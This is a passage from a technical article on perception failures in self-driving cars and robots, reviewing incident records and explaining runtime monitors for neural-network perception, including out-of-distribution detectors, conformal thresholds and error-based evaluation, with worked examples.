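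Cameras can also lose their view of the road entirely. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation of about 2.4 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving, a camera-based driver-assistance system that requires the driver to stay attentive. The investigation followed four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The agency set out to assess whether the system could detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately. This ability is separate from detecting pedestrians, because a system that recognises glare can still slow down or alert the driver when the glare hides a pedestrian completely. Knowing that a crash happened in glare is not enough to tell which of these abilities the system lacked, or whether its training images had included similar glare.

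### Outside the road

There are few public records of perception failures in delivery robots, drones, warehouse robots and surgical robots. NHTSA's recall rules cover only motor vehicles and their equipment, and few other robots have a regulator that publishes a comparable account of each defect, including dates and what the machine did. A warehouse operator can usually deal with a robot that drops a box or blocks an aisle without telling anyone outside the company. Surgical robots have a longer history of public incident reports, but surgeons control most of these machines directly, so their failures provide little evidence about automatic perception. The shortage of documented cases is therefore only weak evidence that perception failures are rare in these settings. It also means that estimates of how often fixes work rely mainly on cases from two robotaxi companies.

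### How much risk do these incidents represent?

Recall notices describe failures but not how many miles the cars drove without one. Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding about two million a week, as NHTSA noted when it first looked into the school-bus incidents. At that rate, a situation that arises once in ten million miles would come up about every five weeks. The agency used similar reasoning to conclude that there had likely been earlier, unreported incidents with school buses.

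Human drivers also pass stopped school buses. School Bus Fleet reports that Austin recorded thousands of violations in one school year, the vast majority by human drivers. Education Week (2026) gives a survey-based national estimate of 42 million violations a year. Americans drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles a year, so that is about one violation per 76,000 miles. Waymo's 12 citations came within about seven weeks, or 14 million miles, which is one per 1.2 million miles. This comparison makes Waymo look better than it should, because a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and acts on it, while the survey estimate is meant to cover all violations.

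Rivers cites Waymo's figure of 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes the company's claim of twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. Both figures could be broadly right and still reveal little about the hazards in this section, since crash rates would leave out all 24 closed-lane incidents, none of which led to a collision. Deaths are even harder to compare because they are so rare. US roads see a little over one death per 100 million miles, so at two million miles a week since July 2025, a fleet with an average death rate would be expected to have had only about three deaths by December 2026.

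Caution can also cause harm that shows up in crash statistics. In April 2024, a motorcycle ran into the back of a Zoox test vehicle in Las Vegas after the software braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist alongside, according to a filing with NHTSA. Four days later, another motorcycle hit a Zoox test vehicle from behind in San Francisco.

### Will more data solve it?

Developers often reply that each incident gives them data they can use to prevent the next one. They can retrain the network on similar scenes, simulate variations that no car has encountered, and send the improved software to every vehicle within days. A human driver who learns from a near miss cannot pass on the lesson as efficiently.

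The reply is strongest when engineers already know what went wrong. After an incident in April 2025, Zoox paused its driverless service and used simulation to establish that the fault could occur only above 40 mph. It told NHTSA that it then reopened its slower areas, identified the root cause the next day, and tested new software in simulation and on test vehicles with human drivers. The software passed Zoox's safety checks on 15 April, five days after Zoox established the speed limit of the fault. Simulation worked well here because the engineers had a specific failure to reproduce and could vary one condition at a time.

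Rare events are harder to simulate usefully. In February 2026 Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, a system that generates artificial driving scenes, including events its cars would almost never record. Such a tool could produce thousands of smoke-covered fire scenes without a real fire. But someone still has to think to ask for smoke, or find a way to search automatically for situations the software handles badly. The artificial sensor data must also be accurate in every way that matters. If simulated smoke returns too few laser reflections, for instance, a network trained on it may learn to handle the simulated smoke but not real smoke.

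Retraining has a similar limit. As in the earlier fog and robot-arm tests, it can help with stronger versions of the changes in the new data, but it does little for kinds of change the data leave out. Updates can also create faults, as Waymo's August 2025 release did when it made cars drive past school buses they had been waiting for. Frequent updates let a company correct errors faster, but it has to check each time that older abilities still work.

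One can put a rough number on how many surprises remain. Suppose a company logs N unusual events and sorts them into types, and n₁ of those types have appeared exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is

chance that the next event is of a new type ≈ n₁ / N

If 300 of 1,000 logged events are of types seen only once, about 30% of the next events will be of types missing from the log. If one event is removed from the log, its type will be missing from the other 999 only if it was the sole event of that type, which is true of 300 events. The removed event stands in for the next one, so the 30% of events that would look new when removed estimates the share of future events that will be new.

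The estimate assumes that events are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and robotaxis violate both conditions. Seven cars entering closed lanes on one day are closer to one event than to seven, and a company that expands into a snowy city changes the distribution. The estimate also depends on how finely people sort the events. If they assign 200 of the 300 single events to broader types already in the log, it falls to 10%. Many new types would also be as harmless as the turquoise bollard.

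More data reduces the share of surprises, but often slowly. When there are many rare types, the share might fall with the square root of the number of events logged. The 30% would then become 15% after 4,000 events and 3% after 100,000. The number of surprises can still rise if the fleet grows. If a company goes from 100 unusual events a week to 1,000 while the share of new types drops from 30% to 10%, each mile becomes safer in this respect, but the number of new situations, which is what regulators and the public see, rises from 30 a week to 100.

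Good–Turing also doesn't measure whether the software handles the types already in the log. Waymo had logged cars entering closed freeway lanes by April, and the same type of event happened again in October, after a recall and a software update. The log is also incomplete, because an event enters it only if a person or software notices something wrong. If a network fails to detect a pedestrian who steps back onto the kerb in time, the log shows an ordinary journey.

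## What can a runtime monitor observe, and how does it decide?

A runtime monitor cannot directly check whether a network's list of objects is right, because the human-drawn labels that developers use in testing are not available at runtime. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan explain in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (2023) that this sets perception apart from much other software, where a monitor can measure the state it is checking. A perception monitor needs indirect evidence instead, such as an image darker than any training image, or a pedestrian who disappears from the list for one frame. Most monitors turn this evidence into a number and raise an alarm when the number crosses a threshold.

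### Three kinds of monitor

Dario and colleagues sort monitors by what they check. An ODD monitor checks whether the robot is operating under the conditions it was designed for. An OOD monitor compares the input with the training data, without using the network. An out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor examines the network's internal values or output for signs of error. Their runway detector uses the three in series. The first two can reject an image before the network runs, and the OMS monitor checks the network's response to the remaining images.

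This use of "OOD monitor" is narrower than usual. Many published OOD detectors measure the network's features. Dario and colleagues count these detectors as OMS monitors because unusual features could come from an unusual image or from the network processing an ordinary one incorrectly.

Two surveys from 2025 classify runtime monitors differently. Schotschneider and colleagues consider only monitors that leave the network unmodified, and group them by whether they check its inputs, internal values or outputs. Their scheme has no separate category for checks on the robot's position or the weather. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) first divides monitors by whether they are part of the network. "Internal" mechanisms are networks that estimate how far their own predictions can be trusted, while "external" ones are separate components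 that monitor the inputs, hidden layers, outputs or other sensors. Classifying monitors by access suits an engineer who has bought a network and cannot access its internals. Dario and colleagues' classification is more useful for finding which kinds of danger a robot's monitors do not cover, so the account below follows it.

### Checking the operating conditions

An ODD monitor usually consists of range checks. It reads a set of measurements v₁, v₂ and so on, and accepts the situation only if

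aᵢ ≤ vᵢ ≤ bᵢ for every i

where aᵢ and bᵢ are limits that people wrote down. For the runway detector, Dario and colleagues checked three measures of the aircraft's position and three of its attitude. Roll and yaw had to be within 10 degrees either way, and pitch between 8 degrees nose-down and level. An aircraft rolled by 12 degrees would fail even if everything else were perfect. For the delivery robot, the measurements could be its position in the district, its speed, the time of day and the air temperature.

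These checks take a handful of comparisons and need no access to the network. Engineers can also read and verify the rules, which makes certification easier. But a monitor can only check what some sensor measures. Dario and colleagues' ODD also required clear daylight without fog or rain, but their dataset did not record the weather, so their monitor did not check it. Similarly, a warm reading from the delivery robot's thermometer can rule out fresh snow, but a cold reading cannot show whether old snow remains.

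Developers can learn the limits from simulation when nobody can write them by hand. The tutorial by Cheng and colleagues describes a method that runs a trained system many times in simulation. It then fits a decision tree (a branching list of yes-or-no questions) to predict from observable conditions when the system will misbehave.

### Comparing the image with the training images

The simplest OOD monitors summarise each image in a few numbers. Dario and colleagues used brightness, colour saturation, entropy and the amount of edges. Entropy measures how evenly an image uses the available grey levels:

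H = −Σ p_g log₂ p_g

where p_g is the share of pixels at grey level g. A blank grey frame has an entropy of 0, and a frame that uses all 256 levels equally has an entropy of 8. Thick fog squeezes the picture into fewer levels and blurs its edges, so it lowers both entropy and the amount of edges.

The procedure has three steps:

1. Compute the four numbers for every training image and fit a smooth curve to the distribution of each.
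2. Choose cut-offs in the tails of each curve, for example at the most extreme 1%.
3. At runtime, compute the same numbers for the new image and reject it if any of them is beyond its cut-offs.

If each check rejects the lowest 1% and the highest 1% of values seen in ordinary images, the four together will reject between 2% and 8% of ordinary images, depending on how often the same image is extreme on more than one check. The checks need only a few passes over the pixels. Because each number is checked separately, the monitor accepts an unusual combination of ordinary values. It also accepts an image of a horse on a sunny pavement, because the horse hardly changes any of the four numbers.

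A reconstruction monitor uses more of the picture. Its developers train a second network, an autoencoder, to compress each training image into a short code and rebuild the image from it. The score is the reconstruction error

‖x − x̂‖²

where x is the image and x̂ the rebuilt version. The autoencoder has only learned to rebuild familiar scenes, so unfamiliar ones should come out worse. Koutsoukos, in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, puts the cost of this at about that of running the perception network itself. He also describes a cheaper alternative, deep support vector data description, which trains a network φ to map all the training images close to one central point c. The score is then the distance ‖φ(x) − c‖², and needs only one pass and no rebuilding.

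Autoencoders reconstruct fine detail poorly even in familiar images, so a gravel path might produce a larger error than a smooth but unfamiliar object. Koutsoukos multiplies the error at each pixel by that pixel's influence on the perception network's output, so errors on gravel count for little if gravel barely affects that output. The monitor then needs access to the perception network and is no longer a pure OOD monitor in Dario and colleagues' sense. Ferreira and colleagues warn that an autoencoder without that link may learn different features from the perception network and generalise differently.

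### Measuring the network's features

Feature-based monitors avoid this mismatch by using the perception network's own features. They measure how far a new image's features lie from those of the training images, as Schmidt and colleagues' detector for covariate shift does.

With a single feature, the natural measure is the z-score, (z − μ)/σ, where μ is the feature's mean over the training images and σ its standard deviation. A common rule rejects anything beyond 3 in either direction. With many features, separate z-scores miss unusual combinations, and the Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

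d(z) = √( (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) )

Here z and μ are lists of features and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together. Suppose two features each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. The inputs (2, 2) and (2, −2) have z-scores of the same size, so both would pass. Their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9. The second is larger because the training images almost never combined a high value of one feature with a low value of the other.

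The usual z-score cut-off of 3 assumes that the feature follows a bell curve, in which case only about 0.3% of familiar inputs exceed it. Cheng and colleagues recommend Chebyshev's inequality as safer because it holds for any distribution. It guarantees only that at most about 11% of familiar inputs will exceed 3, so a monitor that relies on the bell curve could have almost 40 times as many false alarms as its designers expect.

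Nearest-neighbour monitors assume no particular shape for the distribution of training features. They store these features and measure the distance from the new input to the closest one, or to the k-th closest to reduce the effect of a single stray training image. The drawbacks are memory use and search time. Storing 1,000 features for each of 100,000 images takes about 400 megabytes at four bytes per number, and a simple search goes through all of it for every frame.

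Box abstraction stores only two numbers per neuron, the smallest and largest values it took on the training images, widened by a small margin δ:

mᵢ = min(zᵢ) − δ and Mᵢ = max(zᵢ) + δ

The monitor raises an alarm if any neuron's value leaves its range. A related method records only whether each neuron was on or off. It stores every on/off pattern that occurred in training and raises an alarm if a new pattern differs from all of them in more than a set number of neurons.

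Dario and colleagues built their monitor's boxes from the values behind each runway box that the network predicted, using only correct detections, so the monitor's boxes describe where the network was right and not just where the data lay. But a monitor that works on predicted boxes has nothing to measure when the network misses a pedestrian completely, because the network has predicted no box. Some monitors use the features of the whole scene to look for missed objects. Schotschneider and colleagues describe one for lidar detectors that finds errors better from the network's earlier layers than from its last. Unlike monitors based on boxes or distances, those that learn to predict errors in this way need examples of the network failing.

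### A worked example

Suppose a network has two features and the developers have five training images. The box monitor uses a margin of 0.5. For the nearest-neighbour monitor, the developers measure the distance from each training vector to the nearest other one and use the largest of these distances as the threshold. A new image has the features (5, 2).

| Training vector | Distance to its closest companion | Distance to the new input (5, 2) |
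|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.00 | 4.12 |
| (2, 1) | 1.00 | 3.16 |
| (1, 3) | 2.00 | 4.12 |
| (6, 6) | 1.41 | 4.12 |
| (5, 7) | 1.41 | 5.00 |

The first feature ranges from 1 to 6 in training and the second from 1 to 7. With the margin, the box runs from 0.5 to 6.5 on the first feature and from 0.5 to 7.5 on the second. Both values of the new input are inside the box, so the box monitor accepts it. The nearest training vector is 3.16 away, which exceeds the threshold of 2.00, so the nearest-neighbour monitor raises an alarm.

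They disagree because the training vectors form two groups, one with low values of both features and one with high values, and the single box also covers the empty corners between them. If the developers first sort the vectors into groups and draw one box around each, the boxes run from (0.5, 0.5) to (2.5, 3.5) and from (4.5, 5.5) to (6.5, 7.5). The new input is outside both boxes, so the monitors agree. The opposite disagreement can occur with an input at (6.8, 6), which is outside every box but only 0.8 from a training vector, so only the box monitors would reject it. These results don't show whether the network misread either image.

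### Using the output

The simplest output monitor raises an alarm when the network's highest softmax confidence is below a threshold. But unfamiliar inputs can get high confidence, as in the earlier tests on house numbers and classrooms. When Cheng and colleagues showed 10,000 pictures of clothing to a network trained on handwritten digits, it gave about 4,000 of them a confidence above 0.95.

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant T before the softmax. With T = 3, a two-class lead of 4 becomes 1.33 and the confidence drops from 0.98 to 0.79. With only two classes, this cannot improve the monitor, because it shrinks every lead by the same factor, which has the same effect as moving the threshold. With more classes, the lower-scoring classes affect the confidence more, which can change which inputs score lowest. In the clothing test, a monitor with T = 3 and a threshold of 0.6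 rejected many of the clothing images and kept the digits. Cheng and colleagues present this test as an example of poor data collection, since clothing was the only unfamiliar material in it. ODIN combines temperature scaling with a slight change to the image in the direction that raises the top score, on the theory that this raises the score more for familiar images. That requires a second, backward pass through the network.

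The energy score keeps information that softmax discards:

E(x) = −log Σ exp(f_k)

where f_k is the logit for class k. Two inputs with logits (10, 6) and (4, 0) both have a lead of 4 and a confidence of 0.98, but their energies are −10.02 and −4.02. The second input excites both classes much less, and a monitor that rejects high energies could reject it and keep the first. Confidence and energy cost almost nothing to compute and need only the logits, though developers designed them mainly for classifiers, and a detector produces a set of logits for each candidate box.

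Several predictions for the same image contain more information than one. An ensemble is a group of separately trained networks. Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar effect from a single network by randomly switching off some neurons and repeating the prediction. In both cases the score can be the variance of the N answers

(1/N) Σ (p_n − p̄)²

where p_n is one answer and p̄ their average. Suppose five networks give a pedestrian confidences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. The average is 0.6 and the variance 0.108. If all five had said 0.6, the average would be the same but the variance zero. The first result suggests that the training data did not settle how to treat this input, the second that the picture itself is ambiguous. If one prediction takes 20 milliseconds, 20 in succession take 0.4 seconds, during which a car at 15 m/s travels 6 m. Running them in parallel saves time but needs more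 hardware. Networks that share the same training images may also share a blind spot, and then all of them can miss the pedestrian with no disagreement at all.

### Consistency across sensors and across time

A second sensor can reveal a missed object that leaves no trace in the camera network's output. For example, the monitor can project lidar points into the camera image and raise an alarm if a solid cluster ahead of the robot falls where the network reported clear ground. Ferreira and colleagues also describe a monitor that compares detections from two cameras with similar views and treats an object detected in only one view as a possible miss. These checks suit geometric questions, such as whether an object is present, but lidar is little help if the network has confused two road signs of the same shape.

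Checks across time need only the object list. The simplest rule raises an alarm if an object disappears for one frame and then returns. Other rules flag an object whose label changes, as happened before the Tempe crash, or a box whose size is implausible for its position in the image, such as a pedestrian near the horizon who fills half the picture. These rules can't detect an object that the network misses in every frame.

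Dario and colleagues count consistency checks as OMS monitors, since they test the network's answers. The table compares the costs of the main methods.

| Monitor | Access it needs | Work per frame |
|---|---|---|
| Range checks | Sensors for position, speed, time or weather | A few comparisons |
| Image statistics | The image and a summary of the training images | A few passes over the pixels |
| Reconstruction error | The image and an autoencoder trained on similar images | About the same as the perception network |
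| Mahalanobis distance | Internal features, with their training mean and covariance | About a million multiplications for 1,000 features |
| Nearest neighbour | Internal features and the stored training features | A search that grows with the training set |
| Boxes or on/off patterns | Internal features and the stored ranges or patterns | A few comparisons per neuron and box; more for a large set of patterns |
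| Confidence or energy | Logits | Almost none |
| Dropout | A network with dropout layers | N predictions instead of one |
| Ensemble | N trained networks | N predictions, and memory for N networks |
| Second sensor | A sensor aligned with the camera | Processing of the second sensor's data |
| Consistency over time | The object list | Little, but more in crowded scenes |

### Setting the threshold

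Developers rarely have a representative collection of the failures they want to catch, so they usually set the threshold from familiar data. They choose a tolerable false-alarm rate α, compute the monitor's score on n familiar examples that they kept out of training, and sort the scores. The threshold is the score at position

⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 examples and α = 0.05, that is the 95th smallest. A new familiar input then has at most a 5% chance of exceeding it, whatever the distribution of scores, provided that the new input and the 99 examples are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them would be equally likely. This is the core of conformal prediction. The guarantee covers false alarms only. It gives no minimum for the share of dangerous inputs the monitor will catch.

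Even a 5% false-positive rate is high for a robot, because at ten frames a second it means a false alarm every two seconds on average. Lowering the rate per frame would help, but the monitor would then miss more out-of-distribution inputs. The monitor could instead wait for evidence from several frames before raising an alarm.

### Adding up evidence over frames

Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, first convert each score into a p-value, the share of the familiar examples that scored at least as high. If 4 out of 200 did, p is 0.02. The p-values for familiar inputs should spread evenly between 0 and 1, while unfamiliar inputs produce many small ones. A single small p-value is weak evidence that an input is unfamiliar, since a rare but familiar scene could also produce one.

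To combine them, the monitor computes a martingale, which works like the winnings of a gambler who starts with one unit and repeatedly bets that the next p-value will be small:

M = Π ε pᵢ^(ε−1)

The product runs over the p-values, and ε, between 0 and 1, sets how boldly the gambler bets. With ε = 0.5, each p-value multiplies the winnings by 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.04 multiplies them by 2.5, and a p-value of 0.64 by 0.625. If the p-values are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, the multiplier averages 1, so the game is fair. In that case, the chance that the winnings ever reach 100 is at most 1%.

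Suppose the alarm sounds when M reaches 100. One odd frame with p = 0.01 raises M from 1 to 5, and three ordinary frames at 0.64 bring it back to about 1.2. But six frames in a row at 0.04 raise M from 1 to 244, and the alarm sounds on the sixth. At ten frames a second, six frames take 0.6 seconds, and a car at 15 m/s travels 9 m in that time. Nobody knows the best ε in advance, so Cai and Koutsoukos average M over all values from 0 to 1.

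Successive video frames violate the assumptions of this betting test because they are nearly identical. A slightly unusual but familiar street produces a long run of small p-values, so the winnings grow even though the scene isn't really new. Koutsoukos describes two ways around this. The distance-based monitor computes M over a sliding window of recent frames and raises an alarm when M passes a threshold. In his simulation, a car approaches a stopped vehicle at 90 to 100 km/h while recording 20 frames a second, so a ten-frame window would span about 13 m of travel.

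The autoencoder version instead generates several slightly different reconstructions of each frame and computes M from their p-values. It then adds up the evidence with a running total known as CUSUM:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + M_(t−1) − δ)

The monitor subtracts a fixed amount δ from S in every frame and raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold τ. With δ = 5 and τ = 50, a single frame with M = 30 raises S from 0 to 25, and each ordinary frame with M = 1 then lowers it by 4. Three consecutive frames with M = 30 raise S from 0 to 75 and trigger the alarm.

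Koutsoukos treats the p-values of the reconstructions as independent. This seems optimistic, because all the reconstructions of a slightly odd frame are likely to have fairly large errors. He acknowledges that the sliding window does not guarantee independent p-values either. Neither version can therefore rely on the 1% bound, so developers have to tune τ on recorded data.

### When one network both sees and acts

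The robot-arm policies in the earlier camera and lighting tests turn images directly into motion, so a monitor may have no object list to check. Unusual images also do not always make these policies fail. Sentinel, the system in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), therefore monitors the robot's behaviour, checking separately for erratic actions and for a lack of progress on the task.

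The check for erratic actions relies on policies that plan several steps ahead. Suppose a policy predicts 16 steps, carries out the first eight, and then predicts another 16. The last eight steps of the old plan and the first eight of the new one describe the same moments. If the policy is working normally, the two should be similar.

Comparing one old plan with one new plan would give false alarms, because many of these policies choose at random among good options. If a policy is equally willing to pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, two sampled plans will disagree half the time although nothing is wrong. Sentinel samples a batch of plans each time and measures the statistical distance D̂ between the two batches. An even split between left and right in both batches gives a distance close to zero. The monitor adds up these distances over the run:

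η_t = Σ D̂(old plans, new plans)

The monitor raises an alarm when the running total η_t exceeds a threshold, which Agia sets from the final totals of successful runs. Using a total lets the monitor catch both a robot that jitters slightly all the time and one that makes a single drastic change of plan. But because the total can only grow, a successful run that takes unusually long may also trigger an alarm.

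Agia proves a conformal limit on false alarms, like the one above, for runs that resemble the successful ones. How tight the limit can be depends on the number of successful runs. He used 50 for each simulated task but only ten for a real robot pushing a chair. With ten, even a threshold at the highest total guarantees only that at most one successful run in 11 will set off the alarm. The method needs no access to the policy's internal values, but the robot must sample many plans at once, which Agia does on a graphics processor.

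A policy can also fail while behaving consistently, by standing still or by confidently putting an object in the wrong place. To catch these failures, Sentinel sends the video so far to a vision-language model, a general-purpose model that answers questions about images. The prompt describes the task and gives the time elapsed and the time limit. The model reasons through the video before it outputs "ok" or "failure". With GPT-4o, a reply took 14 seconds on average. Agia argues that the delay matters less here because a stalled robot needs no urgent intervention. That is reasonable for a misplaced bowl, but less so for an arm that drifts steadily towards a person. The two checks run in parallel, and either can stop the robot. Agia notes that his two categories may not cover every kind of failure.

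### Rules about what the camera should show

Another approach lets engineers state rules about a task and check them on the images. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, use a pretrained image encoder, a network that converts each picture into a list of numbers, its embedding, so that similar scenes get similar lists. An engineer defines a concept by supplying a few reference pictures. The concept counts as present when

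min ‖z_t − z_g‖ ≤ ε

where z_t is the embedding of the current frame, z_g ranges over the reference embeddings and ε is a threshold. Temporal operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" then combine concepts into rules, for example that the gripper must hold the object until it reaches the box.

In one example, the rule is that the arm must never grasp an object, and the reference pictures show the object ungrasped. Over four frames, the distances to the nearest reference picture are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, and the threshold ε is 0.409. The first three frames fall within the threshold and satisfy the rule. The fourth exceeds it, so the monitor raises an alarm as the gripper closes on the object.

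Kapoor and colleagues set ε either to the value that best matches labelled frames overall or by using the conformal procedure to limit how often the monitor fails to recognise a concept that is present. In their navigation test, the second method raised the share of recognised cases from 0.83 to 0.93 but also produced more false recognitions. Whether this setting is safer, as they present it, depends on the rule. A looser threshold makes the monitor more likely to report that a person is near, which is cautious if the rule is to stay away from people. It also makes the monitor more likely to report that the gripper still holds a glass, so it will raise fewer alarms if the rule is never to drop the glass.

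The monitor needs only the camera images, the reference pictures and one encoder pass per frame, with no access to the policy. If the encoder gives two situations nearly the same embedding, no threshold can separate them. In one of five real manipulation recordings, the monitor misordered the steps because their embeddings overlapped.

Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, have a network estimate physical safety margins from images, such as how far the clearance to the nearest pedestrian exceeds 1 m. For the rule "the clearance has stayed sufficient over the last K steps", the margin is the smallest one in that period. The monitor subtracts an allowance q for the network's errors, which it takes from calibration data, and certifies the rule only if

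estimated margin − q ≥ 0

A rule that joins two parts with "and" takes the smaller of their margins, and a rule that joins them with "or" takes the larger. Neither operation can enlarge an error, so one calibration covers every rule that engineers can build from a fixed list of parts. They can then change the rules without retraining the network.

The size of the allowance q depends on what the network predicts. In a simulated crossing, one version estimated seven current margins and kept a history of them, while another directly estimated 70 summaries over periods of different lengths. For a rule about the last 16 steps, the first version needed an allowance of 2.25 and the second needed 0.56, so with an estimated margin of 1.0, only the second could certify the rule. The first version did slightly better over very short periods because it had fewer quantities to learn.

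Both versions met their 90% guarantee on recorded Waymo drives, but the researchers had rendered the images as small overhead views, which are much easier to interpret than a camera picture of a wet street. The guarantee also assumes that new drives resemble the calibration drives. In thick smoke, the network's clearance estimate could be wrong by far more than q, and the monitor might certify a margin that does not exist.

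## Does an out-of-distribution alarm mean the network is wrong?

An out-of-distribution alarm does not by itself mean the network is wrong. In the brightness test from the first section, a classifier still got 55.2% of images right at the second of three brightening steps. If those images count as out of distribution, a monitor that correctly flags all of them will discard more right answers than wrong ones. The network can be right or wrong on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so there are four cases.

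| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| In distribution | A landing aircraft's network finds a runway in clear daylight | A delivery robot misses a pedestrian at noon on an ordinary street |
| Out of distribution | The delivery robot detects a turquoise bollard and drives round it | A car built for Europe misreads a Chinese traffic sign |

A perfect OOD monitor would reject everything in the bottom row, while a perfect error monitor would reject everything in the right-hand column. Unlike the error monitor, the OOD monitor would delay the robot unnecessarily by raising an alarm for the bollard, and would dangerously fail to raise one for the missed pedestrian.

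When the input belongs to a new class, researchers leave the bottom-left cell empty because a classifier with no label for horses cannot label a horse correctly. This standard is stricter than a robot needs, since if the network labels a horse as a cow, the planner can still steer the robot around a large animal.

### Judging a monitor by the errors it rejects

Guérin and colleagues argue that engineers want a monitor to reject wrong answers, and that unfamiliar input is only a proxy for wrong answers. Using this proxy assumes that the network is right on inputs like its training data and wrong on all others. Anyone with labelled test images can count the errors by comparing the network's answers with the labels, so Guérin and colleagues propose scoring monitors on errors directly.

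To test the stand-in, they paired three collections of small images, two of everyday objects and one of house numbers, with nine OOD sets each. Three of each nine came from other collections with no classes in common, three were brightened, blurred or pixelated copies, and three contained deliberate attacks on the network. With two network architectures, this made 54 tests.

They first simulated a perfect OOD monitor, using their knowledge of where each image came from. They measured its recall, the share of the network's errors that the monitor rejected, and its precision, the share of rejected images that the network had got wrong. For new classes, precision was 1 by definition, but median recall was below 0.93, so the monitor missed more than 7% of the errors in most of these tests. Both recall and precision were lower for altered and attacked images.

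These figures depend heavily on the mix of images. If a share q of the inputs is OOD, and the network's accuracy is a on familiar inputs and b on OOD ones, a perfect OOD monitor has

recall = q(1 − b) / [q(1 − b) + (1 − q)(1 − a)]

With a = 0.937, as in the brightness test, and an even mix of familiar images and new classes (b = 0), recall is 0.94. If only one frame in 100 shows a new class, recall drops to 0.14, because most errors then occur on familiar frames. With a network that is right on 99.9% of familiar frames, recall would rise to 0.91. When new classes are rare, unfamiliarity is therefore a reasonable stand-in for error only if the network makes very few mistakes on familiar inputs.

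Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors: Mahalanobis distance, a box monitor, softmax confidence, the energy score, and versions of the last two that first clip the network's largest feature values. The box monitor clearly had the highest recall when the monitors were scored on detecting the network's errors, but not when they were scored on detecting unfamiliar inputs. The benefit of clipping was also clearer in the error scores. A developer who wanted the most cautious monitor and relied on an OOD ranking could therefore have picked the wrong one. Every monitor except the box monitor, which needs no threshold, used the threshold that best balanced precision and recall, so the comparison shows the monitors at their best and not as a robot would run them.

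Focusing on errors also changed how they built a monitor. One of their networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and a box drawn around all the training features has to be larger to include such outliers. Leaving out the misclassified images raised the box monitor's mean recall from 0.75 to 0.77, while mean precision stayed at about 0.68.

### Why the rankings change

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) traced one reversal to its cause in *ImageNet-OOD*. They assembled 31,807 images from 637 classes outside ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Both sets came from the same larger source, so that they would differ in little except class.

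They scored monitors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of inputs a monitor rightly rejects against the share it wrongly rejects as the threshold varies. The area under it is the chance that a random input the monitor should reject gets a higher suspicion score than a random input it should keep. A perfect monitor scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. If three familiar images have suspicion scores of 1, 2 and 4 and two unfamiliar ones have 3 and 5, the unfamiliar image scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

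| Monitor | AUROC for new classes | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.798 | 0.869 |
| Largest logit | 0.805 | 0.841 |
| Energy | 0.799 | 0.831 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.648 | 0.659 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.593 | 0.550 |

The figures are averages over 13 networks. The largest logit is slightly better than confidence at finding new classes but worse at finding errors, even though every image of a new class also counts as an error. The difference comes from the familiar images that the network got wrong. Yang and colleagues found that the largest logit gives these images more reassuring scores than confidence does. A monitor can therefore rank higher at OOD detection, where the goal is to keep familiar images, while letting through more of the network's errors.

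Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, independently argued for scoring monitors on how well they detect the network's errors. They found that none of the published methods they tested beat simple softmax baselines across a realistic range of conditions. They also warned that some monitors require changes to the network's training, which alter the errors it makes, so a monitor could score well by making the network worse in ways that are easy to detect. They prefer to measure the error rate among accepted inputs, averaged over all thresholds, because this also penalises a monitor for making the network less accurate.

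### What a classifier's features leave out

Li and colleagues raise the more basic objection that neither feature-based nor confidence-based monitors measure whether an input came from a different distribution. A feature-based monitor measures whether the input produces unusual features, and a confidence-based monitor measures whether the network is unsure which known class to choose. A network trained only to separate known classes may not contain the information needed to tell whether an input came from a different distribution.

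In their smallest demonstration, they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and its features for dogs largely overlapped with those for cats. The network correctly classified 95% of test images from its three classes. When they used Mahalanobis distance to pick out the dogs, the AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance.

To find out how far this problem persists in larger networks, Li and colleagues built what they call an oracle. They took four networks trained on ImageNet and, for each, trained a linear classifier to separate the features of familiar images from those of unfamiliar ones. A monitor on a robot would not have the unfamiliar examples in advance, so the oracle should show roughly the best that a feature-based monitor could do. On held-out images from the harder sets, it still could not separate the two groups cleanly. Even with a much larger network pretrained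 on internet-scale data, its AUROC was more than 0.05 below perfect on the ImageNet-OOD images. Li and colleagues call this shortfall irreducible, which is a little too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might separate the same features better.

Real monitors did considerably worse than the oracle, largely because they give weight to features that don't help detection. When Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar images to choose which directions in feature space to keep, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 0.10 on average. But the directions that worked best for one unfamiliar set made detection worse on others, so an engineer can't choose them before knowing what the robot will meet. Confidence also did poorly, since thresholds that kept 95% of familiar images accepted an average of 66.5% of unfamiliar ones across 14 networks and three unfamiliar sets.

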